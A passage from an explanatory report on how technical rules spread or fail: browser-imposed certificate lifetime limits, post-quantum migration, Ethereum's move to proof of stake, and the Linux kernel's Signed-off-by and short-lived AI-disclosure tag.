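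Google's threat had failed, probably because half the voting browser makers opposed the limit and CAs could reasonably doubt that Google would act alone.

Sleevi tried again in 2019 with a stronger numerical argument. A CA could check who controlled a domain, reuse the result for 825 days, and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake in the check could last four and a half years. Limiting both periods to 398 days would cut that to a little over two years. Shorter lifetimes would also leave less room for backdating, which WoSign had used to get around the SHA-1 ban. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that the whole browser side agreed this time, but only 35 percent of CAs did, so the proposal failed again.

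### Apple acts alone

In February 2020 Apple told a forum meeting that it would impose the limit anyway. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) reported that Safari would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days, and that Apple might also stop trusting the CA that issued it. Existing certificates would remain valid until they expired. The rule also did not apply to certificates from companies' private CAs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*.

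One browser maker was enough because a website normally uses the same certificate for everybody. A shop cannot buy a two-year certificate for its Chrome customers if iPhones refuse it, so the strictest browser's rule becomes the rule for all. Like the SHA-1 ban, a common limit also kept CAs from undercutting one another. (AI models differ here. A fine-tuner whom one host turns away can upload the same file to another, and users can run it from there.)

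In May, Mozilla asked every CA in its programme about its plans. Wilson (2020), in *Ballot SC31*, reported that many disliked how the requirement had come about, but all would comply by 1 September. Wilson, who had moved from DigiCert to Mozilla since the SHA-1 dispute, added that Mozilla would enforce the limit regardless of how the forum voted.

Sleevi then proposed writing the browsers' separate rules, including this one, into the forum's shared requirements. Voting no could no longer save the two-year certificate and could only raise CAs' costs, because CAs prove compliance to all browsers with one set of audits based on the shared requirements. Sleevi warned that if those requirements fell behind the browsers' rules, browser makers might demand separate audits at the CAs' expense.

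Of the 20 CAs that voted against a 398-day limit in 2019, seven voted yes on CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020), four voted no, one abstained and eight did not vote. The ballot bundled the limit with many less contentious rules, so the seven may not have come to favor the limit itself. But ten months is too short for renewal to have become much easier, and Apple's announcement is the obvious explanation for their change of vote.

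Entrust was among the four that still voted no. Bailey (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, objected that the shared requirements should be best practices adopted by consensus, and that the forum had rejected this limit the previous autumn. Cisco supported the shorter limit but abstained. Purvis (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, explained that adopting something the forum had rejected set a worrying precedent. Their concerns about the forum were justified, since browser makers now made the decision and CAs ratified it. Site owners, who did most of the extra work, had no vote at any stage.

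### From 398 days to 47

In 2023 Google said it intended to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime to 90 days through "a future policy update or CA/Browser Forum Ballot Proposal" (quoted in Sectigo's *Root Causes 284 90 day SSL certificates are on the way*). After 2020, CAs would have understood "policy update" to mean that Google could impose the limit without a ballot. In 2025 Apple proposed an even lower limit, co-sponsored by Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists no votes against it. Entrust abstained, as did SECOM, the Japanese CA that had opposed the SHA-1 ban.

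CAs had reasons besides fear of another unilateral limit to accept the new one. It arrives in stages, with a final step to 47 days in March 2029, which addresses the old complaint about notice. Software now renews many certificates automatically. CAs also lose little income if they sell a year of service and deliver it as several shorter certificates. SSL.com tells customers in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that certificates have lasted only 198 days since March 2026 but that annual billing is unchanged.

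In its proposal, Apple also argued that short-lived certificates let the web replace an encryption method faster if someone finds a weakness in it, which could happen at any time. This concern has since become urgent.

### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the mathematics that most websites use to agree on encryption keys and to sign certificates. The US standards institute NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Replacing the key agreement method is more urgent than replacing signatures, because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. It is also easier, because the browser and server negotiate the method in the handshake, as they do the TLS version.

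Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key agreement by default in October 2022, but few connections used it until browsers offered it too. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that use grew rapidly when the major browsers enabled it by default. By late October 2025 it protected most of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) puts the share at 73 percent of human connections in December 2026.

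The share is lower when automated programs are included. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts it at 57.3 percent of all requests to Cloudflare in the third quarter, up from 32.0 percent a year earlier. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of this came from defaults, but nearly all of it must have, since hardly any visitors know the setting exists. Every connection in these figures runs to Cloudflare's network, and most of those made by people come from browsers built by a handful of companies. The share may be much lower among sites that run their own servers.

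Even a site that uses Cloudflare may have only half its route protected. The visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, which opens a second connection to the site's own server if it needs to fetch something. To protect that second connection, each of the many server owners has to install software that supports the new method. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes testing customers' servers to find out what they support, so that the company can use post-quantum keys wherever possible. Owners don't have to configure this themselves, but they still have to upgrade their software.

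Certificates are the furthest behind. The connections in the 73 percent still rely on old-style signatures to prove the site's identity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cloudflare says these are harder to replace because they involve long-lived keys and other companies' systems. As with SHA-1, even a site that adopts the new method stays exposed until browsers refuse the old certificates.

### The alarm of December 2026

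On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency advised operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's notice, which cited discoveries by AI companies that affected cryptography now in use. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a separate official statement also denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

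Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), both companies have moved their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

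Cloudflare (2026) had already responded on 3 December by moving its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. It also aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March. So alarm can shorten a timetable within days, at least for companies that control their own systems and employ people who understand the risk. It is too early to know whether they will meet the new dates or whether less prepared organizations will follow. The previous year's jump from 32 to 57 percent of requests came mostly from updates that people installed without noticing, and none of it was due to this alarm.

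In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also urged every organisation to migrate as soon as possible. Those three make most of the world's browsers and took part in every browser decision described above. The statement sets no date for browsers to start refusing the old certificates.

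## How Ethereum moved to proof of stake

On 15 September 2022, the thousands of computers that run Ethereum, a public financial ledger with its own currency, changed how they agree on what the ledger contains, without interrupting its operation. The change, known as the Merge, ended nearly all of Ethereum's electricity use and closed a multibillion-dollar mining business. While a few browser makers could change the web because almost everyone uses their browsers, Ethereum's operators choose among programs from several independent teams. The miners, who had produced every new entry in the ledger, had the most to lose.

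### Miners and validators

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of. Each computer, or node, runs a program called a client, which receives new transactions in batches called blocks, checks them against the rules and adds valid blocks to its copy. The ledger holds balances as well as small programs that act as exchanges, lenders or investment funds. Two clients that follow different rules will eventually disagree about whether a block is valid. From then on they keep separate ledgers with a shared history, a split known as a fork.

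In proof of work, miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle through trial and error. The winner collects fees and newly created ether, Ethereum's currency. To rewrite the ledger, an attacker would need more computing power than the honest miners, so the miners' spending on machines and electricity protects everyone's balance.

In proof of stake, participants called validators each deposit 32 ether. Every 12 seconds the software picks one at random to propose a block, and others vote on it. Validators earn ether for doing this properly, lose some if they go offline and can lose much more if they cheat. An attacker needs a large share of all the deposited ether rather than a large amount of computing hardware.

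### How a change gets in

Kim, who studied Ethereum's governance for the investment firm Galaxy, describes a loose process with no binding votes. Anyone can write an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, and a handful of editors check its format and technical soundness. If it changes the core rules, its author presents it on a developers' call that anyone can join or watch. The teams that build the nine main clients use these calls to decide what goes into the next upgrade, often by rough majority. By May 2024, 61 core proposals had taken effect, while 143 had lapsed or been abandoned by their authors.

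The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that Ethereum's founders set up, organises the calls and employs researchers. It alone funds Geth, the most popular of the clients that process transactions. Companies, grants and donations fund the other teams. When the teams agree on a change, each writes it into its own client, and node operators decide whether to install the new version.

A hard fork is an upgrade that older clients would reject. Operators who ignore it stay on a ledger that follows the old rules, and few people usually want to join them. The main exception came in 2016, after a hacker stole most of the money in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and held 15 percent of all ether. Developers proposed a hard fork to return the money. Holders of only 4.5 percent of ether took part in an advisory vote, and 87 percent of the ether voted was in favour. Some operators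 thought nobody should rewrite a ledger to undo a theft, so they kept the old chain running under the name Ethereum Classic.

Ethereum Classic still exists but has attracted far fewer users and developers than Ethereum. Because it has few miners to protect it, attackers have several times gained a majority of its computing power. So an Ethereum minority can leave with a copy of everything, but it has to find its own developers, users and security.

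### A forecast of one year that took seven

In *Frontier is coming*, Tual (2015) announced for the Ethereum Foundation that all the project's later stages would follow within the coming year. The last stage, Serenity, was to bring proof of stake. The Defiant's *If the Merge Changed Everything Why Does Ethereum Feel the Same?* reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin also expected the switch within nine to twelve months.

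Much of the delay arose because developers did not know how to build a proof-of-stake system. Stateful Works' *Merge Manual* (2022) collects accounts from more than 60 contributors. Age Manning, who worked on the Lighthouse client, says the necessary cryptography did not exist in the early days. Alex Stokes, a Foundation researcher, worked on an early design in which a program on the existing chain would have managed the validators. Later, according to Kim, several teams set out to build a new chain that would replace Ethereum entirely. Developers decided only after that to keep the existing ledger and replace its consensus mechanism.

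Nobody outside was holding them to a date. The developers did, however, try to create a deadline for themselves.

### The difficulty bomb

Ethereum's software adjusts the difficulty of the miners' puzzle so that blocks keep arriving at a steady pace. In August 2015, developers added extra difficulty, later called the difficulty bomb, that grew exponentially as the chain got longer. Tual (2015), in *Ethereum Protocol Update 1*, explained that miners would barely notice it for a year. Blocks would then arrive more and more slowly, until the puzzle became too hard to solve and the chain froze in an "Ice Age". Only a hard fork could prevent this. Tual wrote that the scheme therefore guaranteed one within 16 months, and that developers could use the fork to introduce proof of stake.

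A community could still refuse proof of stake by removing the bomb. Bitcoin Magazine's *Ethereum Classic Hard Forks; Defuses ‘Difficulty Bomb’* reports that Ethereum Classic, which had inherited the bomb but did not want proof of stake, removed it with its own hard fork. It did so in January 2017, before the bomb had done any noticeable damage.

The difficulty bomb also did not hold Ethereum's developers to their timetable, because they kept postponing it and by 2022 were setting its date to fit their schedule. Beiko (2022), in *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement*, lists five earlier upgrades that had postponed the bomb and announces a sixth, which pushed it back by 700,000 blocks, or about 100 days. In *Delaying Difficulty Bomb to mid August 2022*, a developer explains that they chose that number by estimating when they could run the Merge and setting the bomb's effects to become noticeable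 then.

The postponements also had drawbacks. When developers acted late, blocks slowed down, and a commenter in the discussion of *EIP-5133*, the last postponement, complained that loyal users were paying higher fees as a result. Fortune (2022) quotes Ben Edgington, who led product work on the Teku client, as hoping that postponing would not delay the Merge, since each extra week of mining produced close to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

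The bomb did have force over people who did nothing. An old client left running would eventually end up on a frozen chain, so anyone who wanted to keep mining had to find developers, write new software and persuade others to install it. About 0.5 percent of Ethereum Classic's computing power stayed on its old chain for a while after the 2017 fork. Arvicco, the project's pseudonymous coordinator, doubted that these miners could start their own currency when the bomb was about to take effect. Opponents of the Merge faced the same problem in 2022, though a group of miners with billions of dollars of equipment could afford to hire a few programmers.

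### Building the new engine beside the old one

Developers launched the proof-of-stake system on 1 December 2020 as a separate blockchain, the Beacon Chain. At first it handled no ordinary payments. Its validators only agreed on who the validators were and how much each had deposited, while miners kept running Ethereum. People who staked ether took a risk, because they could not withdraw it and nobody could tell them when they would be able to. Withdrawals began in April 2023.

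This arrangement tested the new mechanism before anyone's payments depended on it. Kalinin, Ryan and Buterin (2021), in *EIP-3675*, the specification for the Merge, cited the Beacon Chain's record of running without a safety failure as evidence that it was ready. They also kept the change as small as they could. The Merge did not make transactions cheaper, and ordinary holders of ether did not have to do anything.

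After the Merge, each Ethereum node would need to run two connected programs, an execution client to process transactions and a consensus client to follow the validators' votes. Operators who had run only one had to install the other and connect the two. The four main execution clients and five consensus clients made 20 possible pairs, and a misunderstanding between any two client teams could have knocked some nodes off the network.

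Developers therefore rehearsed by switching three public test networks to proof of stake, Ropsten in June 2022, Sepolia in July and Goerli in August. They also ran about 20 shadow forks, in which a private group of nodes copies the real chain and goes through the switch while the original keeps running. A shadow fork tests the software against the size and messiness of the real ledger, which a small test network cannot reproduce.

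Bugs still turned up. The Ethereum Foundation's *Mainnet Merge Announcement* (2022) told operators to skip a Geth release that had a critical database fault and warned that one setting in Lighthouse would stop validators from proposing blocks in the days before the switch. The Foundation had also raised its reward for reporting a critical bug to as much as $1 million. Having several clients made the work harder, but a fault in one team's code would not necessarily stop everyone else.

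### The switch

Hard forks normally take effect at a chosen block number. Kalinin and colleagues considered that unsafe for the move to proof of stake, because an attacker with a small share of the computing power could have built a private branch of easy-to-mine blocks up to that number. A dishonest validator could then have attached the first proof-of-stake block to that branch.

They used total difficulty instead, which is the sum of the difficulties of all the blocks in a chain and so measures the computing work behind it. The last mined block would be the first to satisfy

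total difficulty of the block ≥ 5.875 × 10²² > total difficulty of the block before it.

A branch of easy blocks would not reach that figure any sooner than the real chain. But nobody knew the exact date in advance, because it depended on how much computing power miners were using. In its 24 August announcement, the Foundation could only estimate that the date would fall between 10 and 20 September.

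On 6 September a preparatory upgrade set the consensus clients to check for the Merge's trigger. Many operators were restarting their software at about that time, and *Autopsy of Ethereum's Post-Merge Reward System (2023)* finds that missed voting duties briefly reached 27 percent. During the Merge itself, ForkLog reports that validator participation stayed above 96 percent. The network needs votes representing two-thirds of the stake to make a block final, so the Merge did not come close to interrupting finality.

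Over a longer period, the *Autopsy* finds that the share of voting duties missed rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.9 percent, while the number of missed blocks fell by 36 percent. It attributes the fall to validators losing more when they missed a block, because producing one now earned them transaction fees as well as new ether. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer (2023)* also finds no noticeable drop in successful block proposals during the Merge.

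Moving to proof of stake cut Ethereum's power draw by a factor of roughly 2,700. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) puts the draw before the Merge at around 2.4 gigawatts, comparable to a small country's. The network now draws about 0.9 megawatts on average.

### What the miners lost

According to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022), Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, slightly more than Bitcoin miners, and owned about $15 billion worth of machines. BNN Bloomberg (2022) gives a lower figure for the equipment, over $10 billion, spread among as many as a million people. Miners received about $300 million in newly created ether in the first half of September 2022, going by figures in The Block's *Ethereum mining, staking revenues down more than 50% in September* (2022), and none after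 the 15th.

Ethereum miners had few other uses for their machines. Most were graphics cards, which cannot compete with the specialised hardware used to mine Bitcoin, and Ethereum had supplied around 95 percent of all income from graphics-card mining. Ethereum Classic, the next largest source, paid only 3 percent as much. When the biggest Ethereum miners moved there, they pushed out existing miners who had no part in Ethereum's decision. Bob Summerwill, who ran a group supporting Ethereum Classic, told The Defiant that about 80 percent of the computing power mining it before the Merge had since shut down.

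Some of the miners' lost income went to validators, and some became a saving for everyone who held ether. The network went from creating about 13,500 new ether a day to around 1,800, so new coins diluted existing holdings less. The change therefore benefited a large group of people financially as well as helping the climate. Miners received no compensation. They had known since 2015 that mining would end, but after so many missed dates they could reasonably have kept buying graphics cards.

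### Why miners could not stop it

Developers did worry that they might try. In the *Merge Manual*, Anton Nashatyrev describes a 2021 workshop in Greece where client teams first got the Merge working together. Participants were nervous about how much money the change would cost others, especially miners, and organisers advised them not to publish the workshop's time or place until it was over.

Miners had little leverage over the switch. Every block they mined brought the chain closer to the threshold that triggered it. If many of them had stopped mining, the switch would have come later, but developers had prepared a way to lower the threshold and had already used it on the Ropsten test network. Once the chain reached the threshold, upgraded clients rejected any further mined blocks. Miners could still extend the old chain, but only for people who chose to run software that accepted it.

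So the outcome depended on which chain other people would use, and stablecoin issuers had more influence over that than miners did. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. When a blockchain forks, someone with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 on each chain, but the issuer still has only $1,000 to back them, so it has to choose which set to honour.

On 9 August 2022, in *USDC and Ethereum's Upcoming Merge*, Circle chose the proof-of-stake chain for USDC, which then had more than $45 billion on Ethereum. Tether's *USD₮ Supports ETH Proof-of-Stake Transition* made the same choice for the other leading stablecoin. Both tokens would be worthless on any proof-of-work chain that miners kept running. This would also ruin that chain's lending services and exchanges, because many of their loans and trades depended on the two tokens. For this reason, Blockworks' *Stablecoins Will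 Only Have Value on PoS Ethereum Post-Merge* describes the value of applications as following the stablecoin issuers' choice of chain.

Applications on Ethereum backed the Merge. Fortune (2022) reported on 25 August that Uniswap, one of the largest exchanges running as a program on Ethereum, supported it. Companies that run conventional exchanges were more divided. Bitfinex (2022) published plans to support the switch, but some exchanges stood to earn fees from trading a new coin. Buterin, as quoted by Fortune, dismissed the fork's backers as "a couple of outsiders that basically have exchanges". Each firm that backed proof of stake gave others more reason to do the same, and support had probably passed its tipping point weeks before the Merge.

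Circle and Tether had the power to help or hinder the change, though neither had written it. They sided with proof of stake, which most users already favoured. If Circle had stayed with the miners, the developers would have found the switch in September much harder.

### What became of the miners' fork

Some miners kept running a proof-of-work chain called ETHPoW, whose coin was ETHW. The Defiant reported that within months the chain had 2 percent of Ethereum's former computing power. Its daily rewards were worth only 0.2 percent of what Ethereum had paid its miners, so a miner who moved there earned roughly a tenth as much from the same machine, before electricity costs. Kim found that by May 2024, none of the forks that followed the Merge had meaningful value or much activity.

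The miners were free to leave with an exact copy of the ledger, but the ledger was valuable mostly because other people were willing to accept it. Their exit also did no harm to those who stayed. A downloaded AI model, by contrast, works whether or not anyone else accepts it, and if it is dangerous, it can hurt people who have stopped using it.

### Was there a central authority after all?

Critics argue that Ethereum is decentralized largely in name only. *Taxonomy of Centralization in Public Blockchain Systems (2020)*, a research review, concludes that core developers make the final decision on how to implement changes, and counts the DAO fork among decisions that lacked wide community support. At the time of the fork, 97 percent of nodes ran Geth, the Foundation's own client, so a decision by the Geth team reached nearly everyone who installed updates.

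*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure (2026)* describes a subtler form of control in the debate over ERC-8004, a recent Ethereum standard for applications. Anybody could take part, but a few people with enough time and reputation to stay in the discussion decided which objections were substantive and when the group had reached rough consensus. The imbalance may be smaller for changes to the core rules, which attract far more scrutiny than application standards, but time and reputation also give people influence on developers' calls.

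Two failed proposals suggest that developers cannot do as they like. One followed an accident in 2017, when a user froze over $320 million worth of ether in wallets made by Parity, a company that also built the second most popular client. Parity proposed a hard fork to release the ether. Other developers accepted that the fix was technically sound, but many users objected, and 55 percent of the votes in an advisory poll were against it. Parity withdrew the proposal to avoid splitting the chain.

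The second proposal, ProgPoW, would have changed the mining puzzle to favour graphics cards over specialised machines. Developers approved it on technical grounds several times. In a poll of miners, 77 percent of participants supported it, and a poll of ether holders also came out in favour. But application developers feared a split, and in March 2020 the client teams left it out of the next upgrade. The episode also shows how little influence miners had, even when they were the only people producing blocks.

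In both cases, though, other people stopped a change that client teams were willing to make. Users did not force through a change that the teams opposed in any of the seven episodes Kim examines. The teams are best described as gatekeepers for the main clients, and the Foundation as a convener that also provides some of the funding. The teams can refuse a proposal, and most operators will install whatever they release, but they cannot compel anyone to install it, and they try to avoid releases that a large minority would reject. The Merge did not test the limits of the teams' power, since hardly anyone except the miners opposed it.

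Power has also collected in a few large staking services. According to The Defiant, the staking collective Lido held 29.5 percent of staked ether in late 2022, and three conventional exchanges held another 24 percent. Anyone controlling a third could briefly stop the chain from making blocks final. Most people who stake through such a service never choose which client to run. Still, *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake (2022)* finds that block production was 19 percent less concentrated in the months after the Merge than in the months before, when blocks were mined.

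Bitcoin still uses proof of work and has far less practice with hard forks than Ethereum, which completed 19 in eight years. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution (2023)* finds that the concentration of Bitcoin's miners and developers has had no noticeable effect on how widely decision-making power is spread. That makes contested changes slow, and quantum computers may soon require one, since they threaten the signatures owners use to spend their coins, as well as those on web certificates. Adding a new kind of signature would be easier than getting every owner to move their coins to it, whereas the Merge required no action from people who only held ether. In July 2025 the developer Jameson Lopp and several colleagues proposed a timetable for Bitcoin to stop accepting the old signatures, which would freeze any coins that had not been moved. Supporters preferred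 that to letting a thief take the coins, while opponents called it confiscation. At the end of 2025 Bitcoin had adopted neither a quantum-resistant signature nor a date for retiring the old ones.

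## How the Linux kernel changes its rules, and which rules are obeyed

The kernel is the part of the Linux operating system that controls a computer's hardware and shares its memory and processor among programs. It runs on most web servers and every Android phone. Thousands of people write it, many of them for competing companies, and they coordinate mostly by email. Linus Torvalds, who started the project in 1991, decides what goes into the official version, the mainline. He can reject changes, but he cannot monitor how contributors write them. Contributors have followed one of the project's rules almost without exception for two decades, but they widely ignored another within months of its adoption.

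### From a contributor's email to the mainline

Suppose an engineer at a chip company fixes a fault in a graphics driver, the code that lets the kernel operate a graphics card. The engineer saves the change as a patch, a text file containing the lines to remove and add and the reason for the change. A script called checkpatch checks the patch for formatting mistakes. Another script reads MAINTAINERS, a file that lists who looks after each part of the kernel, and prints the addresses the patch should be sent to.

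Reviewers on the mailing list comment, and the engineer may have to send several revised versions. Once the driver's maintainer accepts the patch, it moves up to the maintainers of the graphics subsystem. Every nine or ten weeks, the subsystem maintainers ask Torvalds to merge what they have collected. Torvalds then publishes a test version, or release candidate, about once a week until the new kernel is ready. The first release candidate for version 7.2 was 7.2-rc1.

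Version 7.3 had taken in 18,533 changes by its seventh release candidate, far more than one person could read. Torvalds relies on the maintainers, who each decide which changes to accept for one part of the kernel. A rule about patches therefore works only if the maintainers apply it.

Companies put up with this process because kernel developers often change how parts of the kernel connect. A developer who makes such a change has to repair all the mainline code that depends on it, but not code that a company keeps to itself. Once the driver is in the mainline, other people help keep it working, and distributions such as Ubuntu, which package Linux for users, deliver it to millions of machines. If a maintainer refuses the patch, the company gets none of these benefits.

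### A signature on every patch

In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM for allegedly putting SCO's code into Linux. The courts later found that SCO did not own the copyrights it was relying on, but the case exposed the project's lack of a systematic record of who had vouched for each piece of code. In May 2004 Torvalds proposed that every patch carry a line reading "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address.

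The person who adds the line certifies a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. They state that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence, and they agree that the project may keep a permanent public record of the contribution. Each maintainer who passes the patch along adds another such line, so anyone can later see who handled it.

A patch without a Signed-off-by line goes back to its sender. Checkpatch reports the omission as an error, and other automatic checks look for it after a maintainer has accepted the patch. Adding the line takes one option on a command that contributors type anyway, and omitting it means losing access to the mainline. Under the adoption rule, that explains why almost everybody complies.

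These checks establish only that the line is there. A contributor who copied the code from an employer can still sign. But the signature gives the project a named person to question or blame, which became more important when contributors began to use AI.

### How disclosure became a rule

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about generating a kernel patch with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The talk surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch, according to *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025). Jonathan Corbet maintains the kernel's documentation and reports on the project for the news site LWN.

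Developers argued that summer about how to label such patches. Supporters of a label wanted to be able to find every patch a particular tool had helped write, in case a court ruled against the tool's maker or the tool turned out to produce a characteristic kind of bug. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information mattered only during review and that recording it permanently would be free advertising. Few people thought a ban would work. Mark Brown expected contributors to use the tools whatever the policy said, and preferred to encourage them to be open about it.

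Senior maintainers discussed the question in December 2025 at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo, an annual invitation-only meeting. They agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

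Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first put the rules in the kernel's main introductory file. Corbet suggested a separate document and said he would apply the second draft if nobody objected, and nobody did. This is a quick way to pass a rule, but no maintainer had committed to rejecting patches that broke it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the code's origin. It also says that contributions made with AI should carry a new "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the exact model version.

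At first, contributors who obeyed the rule were worse off than those who did not, because the checkpatch script flagged the new tag. Van Assche (2026) pointed this out in March in a mailing-list reply to Levin's patch, explaining that nobody had updated the script to recognise the tag. Someone later fixed this.

### What the counts can show

Use of the tag grew quickly. The April figure below comes from LWN (2026) and covers patches waiting to enter the mainline. Many of those patches probably predate the rule's publication.

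| When | Patches counted | With an Assisted-by tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Waiting for version 7.1, well over 12,000 | 105 | Under 1% |
| July 2026 | In 7.2-rc1 | 706 | About 5% |
| October 2026 | In 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, 18,533 | 1,884 | About 10% |

None of these percentages is a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the patches involved AI. If AI helped with 10 percent of the patches in 7.2-rc1, half of those that needed the tag had it, but if AI helped with 90 percent, only about one in eighteen did. The rise from 1 to 10 percent could mean that contributors became more honest, that more of them used AI, or both. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, guessed in October that about 90 percent of contributors use LLMs, but some of them may do so for only a few of their patches.

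In September Torvalds joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for an unusually large release candidate. The tag cannot show whether AI was responsible, because a patch without it may come from someone who used no AI or from someone who did not disclose it. Constantin (2026) suggested otherwise in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*.

Signed-off-by does not have this problem because every patch needs that line, so a maintainer who sees none knows that the contributor has broken the rule. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should adopt a "Not-assisted-by" tag. If every patch had to carry either Assisted-by or Not-assisted-by, maintainers could at least refuse patches with neither, and contributors who wanted to hide their use of AI would have to lie about it in public. Some contributors would still lie, but probably fewer than now leave out the tag.

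### The argument of July 2026

Christian Brauner, a maintainer, asked on 1 July why the project needed to know which model had written what. In the mailing-list thread that followed, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) recalled the two original reasons, copyright rulings and patterns of security bugs, but could not say whether either would be useful. Corbet also gave the figure of 706 patches and wrote that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful". The project should either find a way to enforce disclosure seriously or drop it.

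Vlastimil Babka, whose message Koolstra (2026) quotes, thought the labelling rule was impossible to enforce. A maintainer can confront a contributor whose patch looks machine-written, but the contributor can deny it and nobody can prove otherwise. Babka believed this had already happened in the memory-management subsystem. If maintainers treat labelled patches with more suspicion, the rule penalizes only honest contributors, so people will stop labelling their patches.

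Laurent Pinchart replied that hiding AI use also carries a risk, because maintainers who catch someone will review that person's later patches more strictly or reject them. Stoakes (2026) had given one contributor this warning after finding what he considered overwhelming evidence of hidden AI use. Other developers disagreed, which led to a long and draining discussion. Maintainers could therefore impose a penalty, but each had to defend the decision alone. Stoakes expected that newcomers would eventually start with no trust and have to earn it. Careless AI users would then have made joining the project harder for everyone else.

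Brauner proposed dropping the general rule and letting each subsystem set its own. Hildenbrand (2026) doubted that more subsystem-specific tags would help, and wanted either one very simple rule for the whole kernel or none. He agreed that disclosure was impossible to enforce, but said maintainers could still easily catch the people they cared about, those who used AI irresponsibly.

On 2 July Jeff Layton sent a patch to delete the requirement. Pinchart (2026) quotes his reasons, which were that not everyone followed the rule, it advertised AI companies, and nobody could explain what the information was for. The last point was too strong, since two developers in the discussion of the patch said that they used disclosure to decide how to review a patch, though one of them did not need a formal tag for that. Another participant asked how much help from a model made the tag necessary. Someone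 might let a model write the entire patch, or write it with a model and check it carefully, and the document set no threshold.

Three weeks later, Corbet prepared to apply a smaller change by Brauner that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* was nervous about it because he did not think it was his role to set policy. He asked the project's Technical Advisory Board, where the document had originated, whether it agreed to the change. He also said that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags from patches before accepting them, and asked whether the shorter version would stop this. If maintainers delete the tag, even a contributor who obeys the rule leaves no public record of it.

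The Linux kernel documentation later adopted the shorter form, which removed the advertising but also most of the tag's original purpose. If a court ruled against one AI company, people could no longer use the tag to identify which patches that company's model had helped to write.

### Dropping the tag

The Maintainers Summit met again in Prague on 8 October 2026, and the roughly 30 developers there agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) summarises LWN's account of the meeting. Some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it but did not disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use LLMs. Few maintainers asked about it. Torvalds worried that a compulsory tag might discourage people from using AI tools at all. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful but was in the minority.

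Levin, who had written the rule, sent the patch to remove it the next day. Pinchart argued that the project should still state what it expects, even if some contributors ignore it. Torvalds answered sarcastically that perhaps they should give up compilers too, and said what matters is whether people understand the code they send. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported on 16 October that several prominent maintainers supported Levin's patch but nobody had merged it yet. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, considered the outcome certain because key maintainers had already decided.

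Maintainers at the summit still wanted contributors to explain how they had made a patch, but they wanted the explanation in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches and does not enter the permanent history. Contributors must also still sign their patches. A contributor who submits an AI's code under a Signed-off-by line is responsible for it, whether or not anyone knows an AI wrote it.

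Maintainers can also examine the patch itself, which does not depend on the contributor's honesty. Posch reports that Kicinski has secured a budget for using Meta's LLMs in review, and that several leading models check each patch to filter out false findings. This review can find bugs but cannot establish where the code came from. Model documentation has the same limit, since a host can test an uploaded model but mostly has to take the uploader's word for how it was made.

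### Sanctions and the list of maintainers

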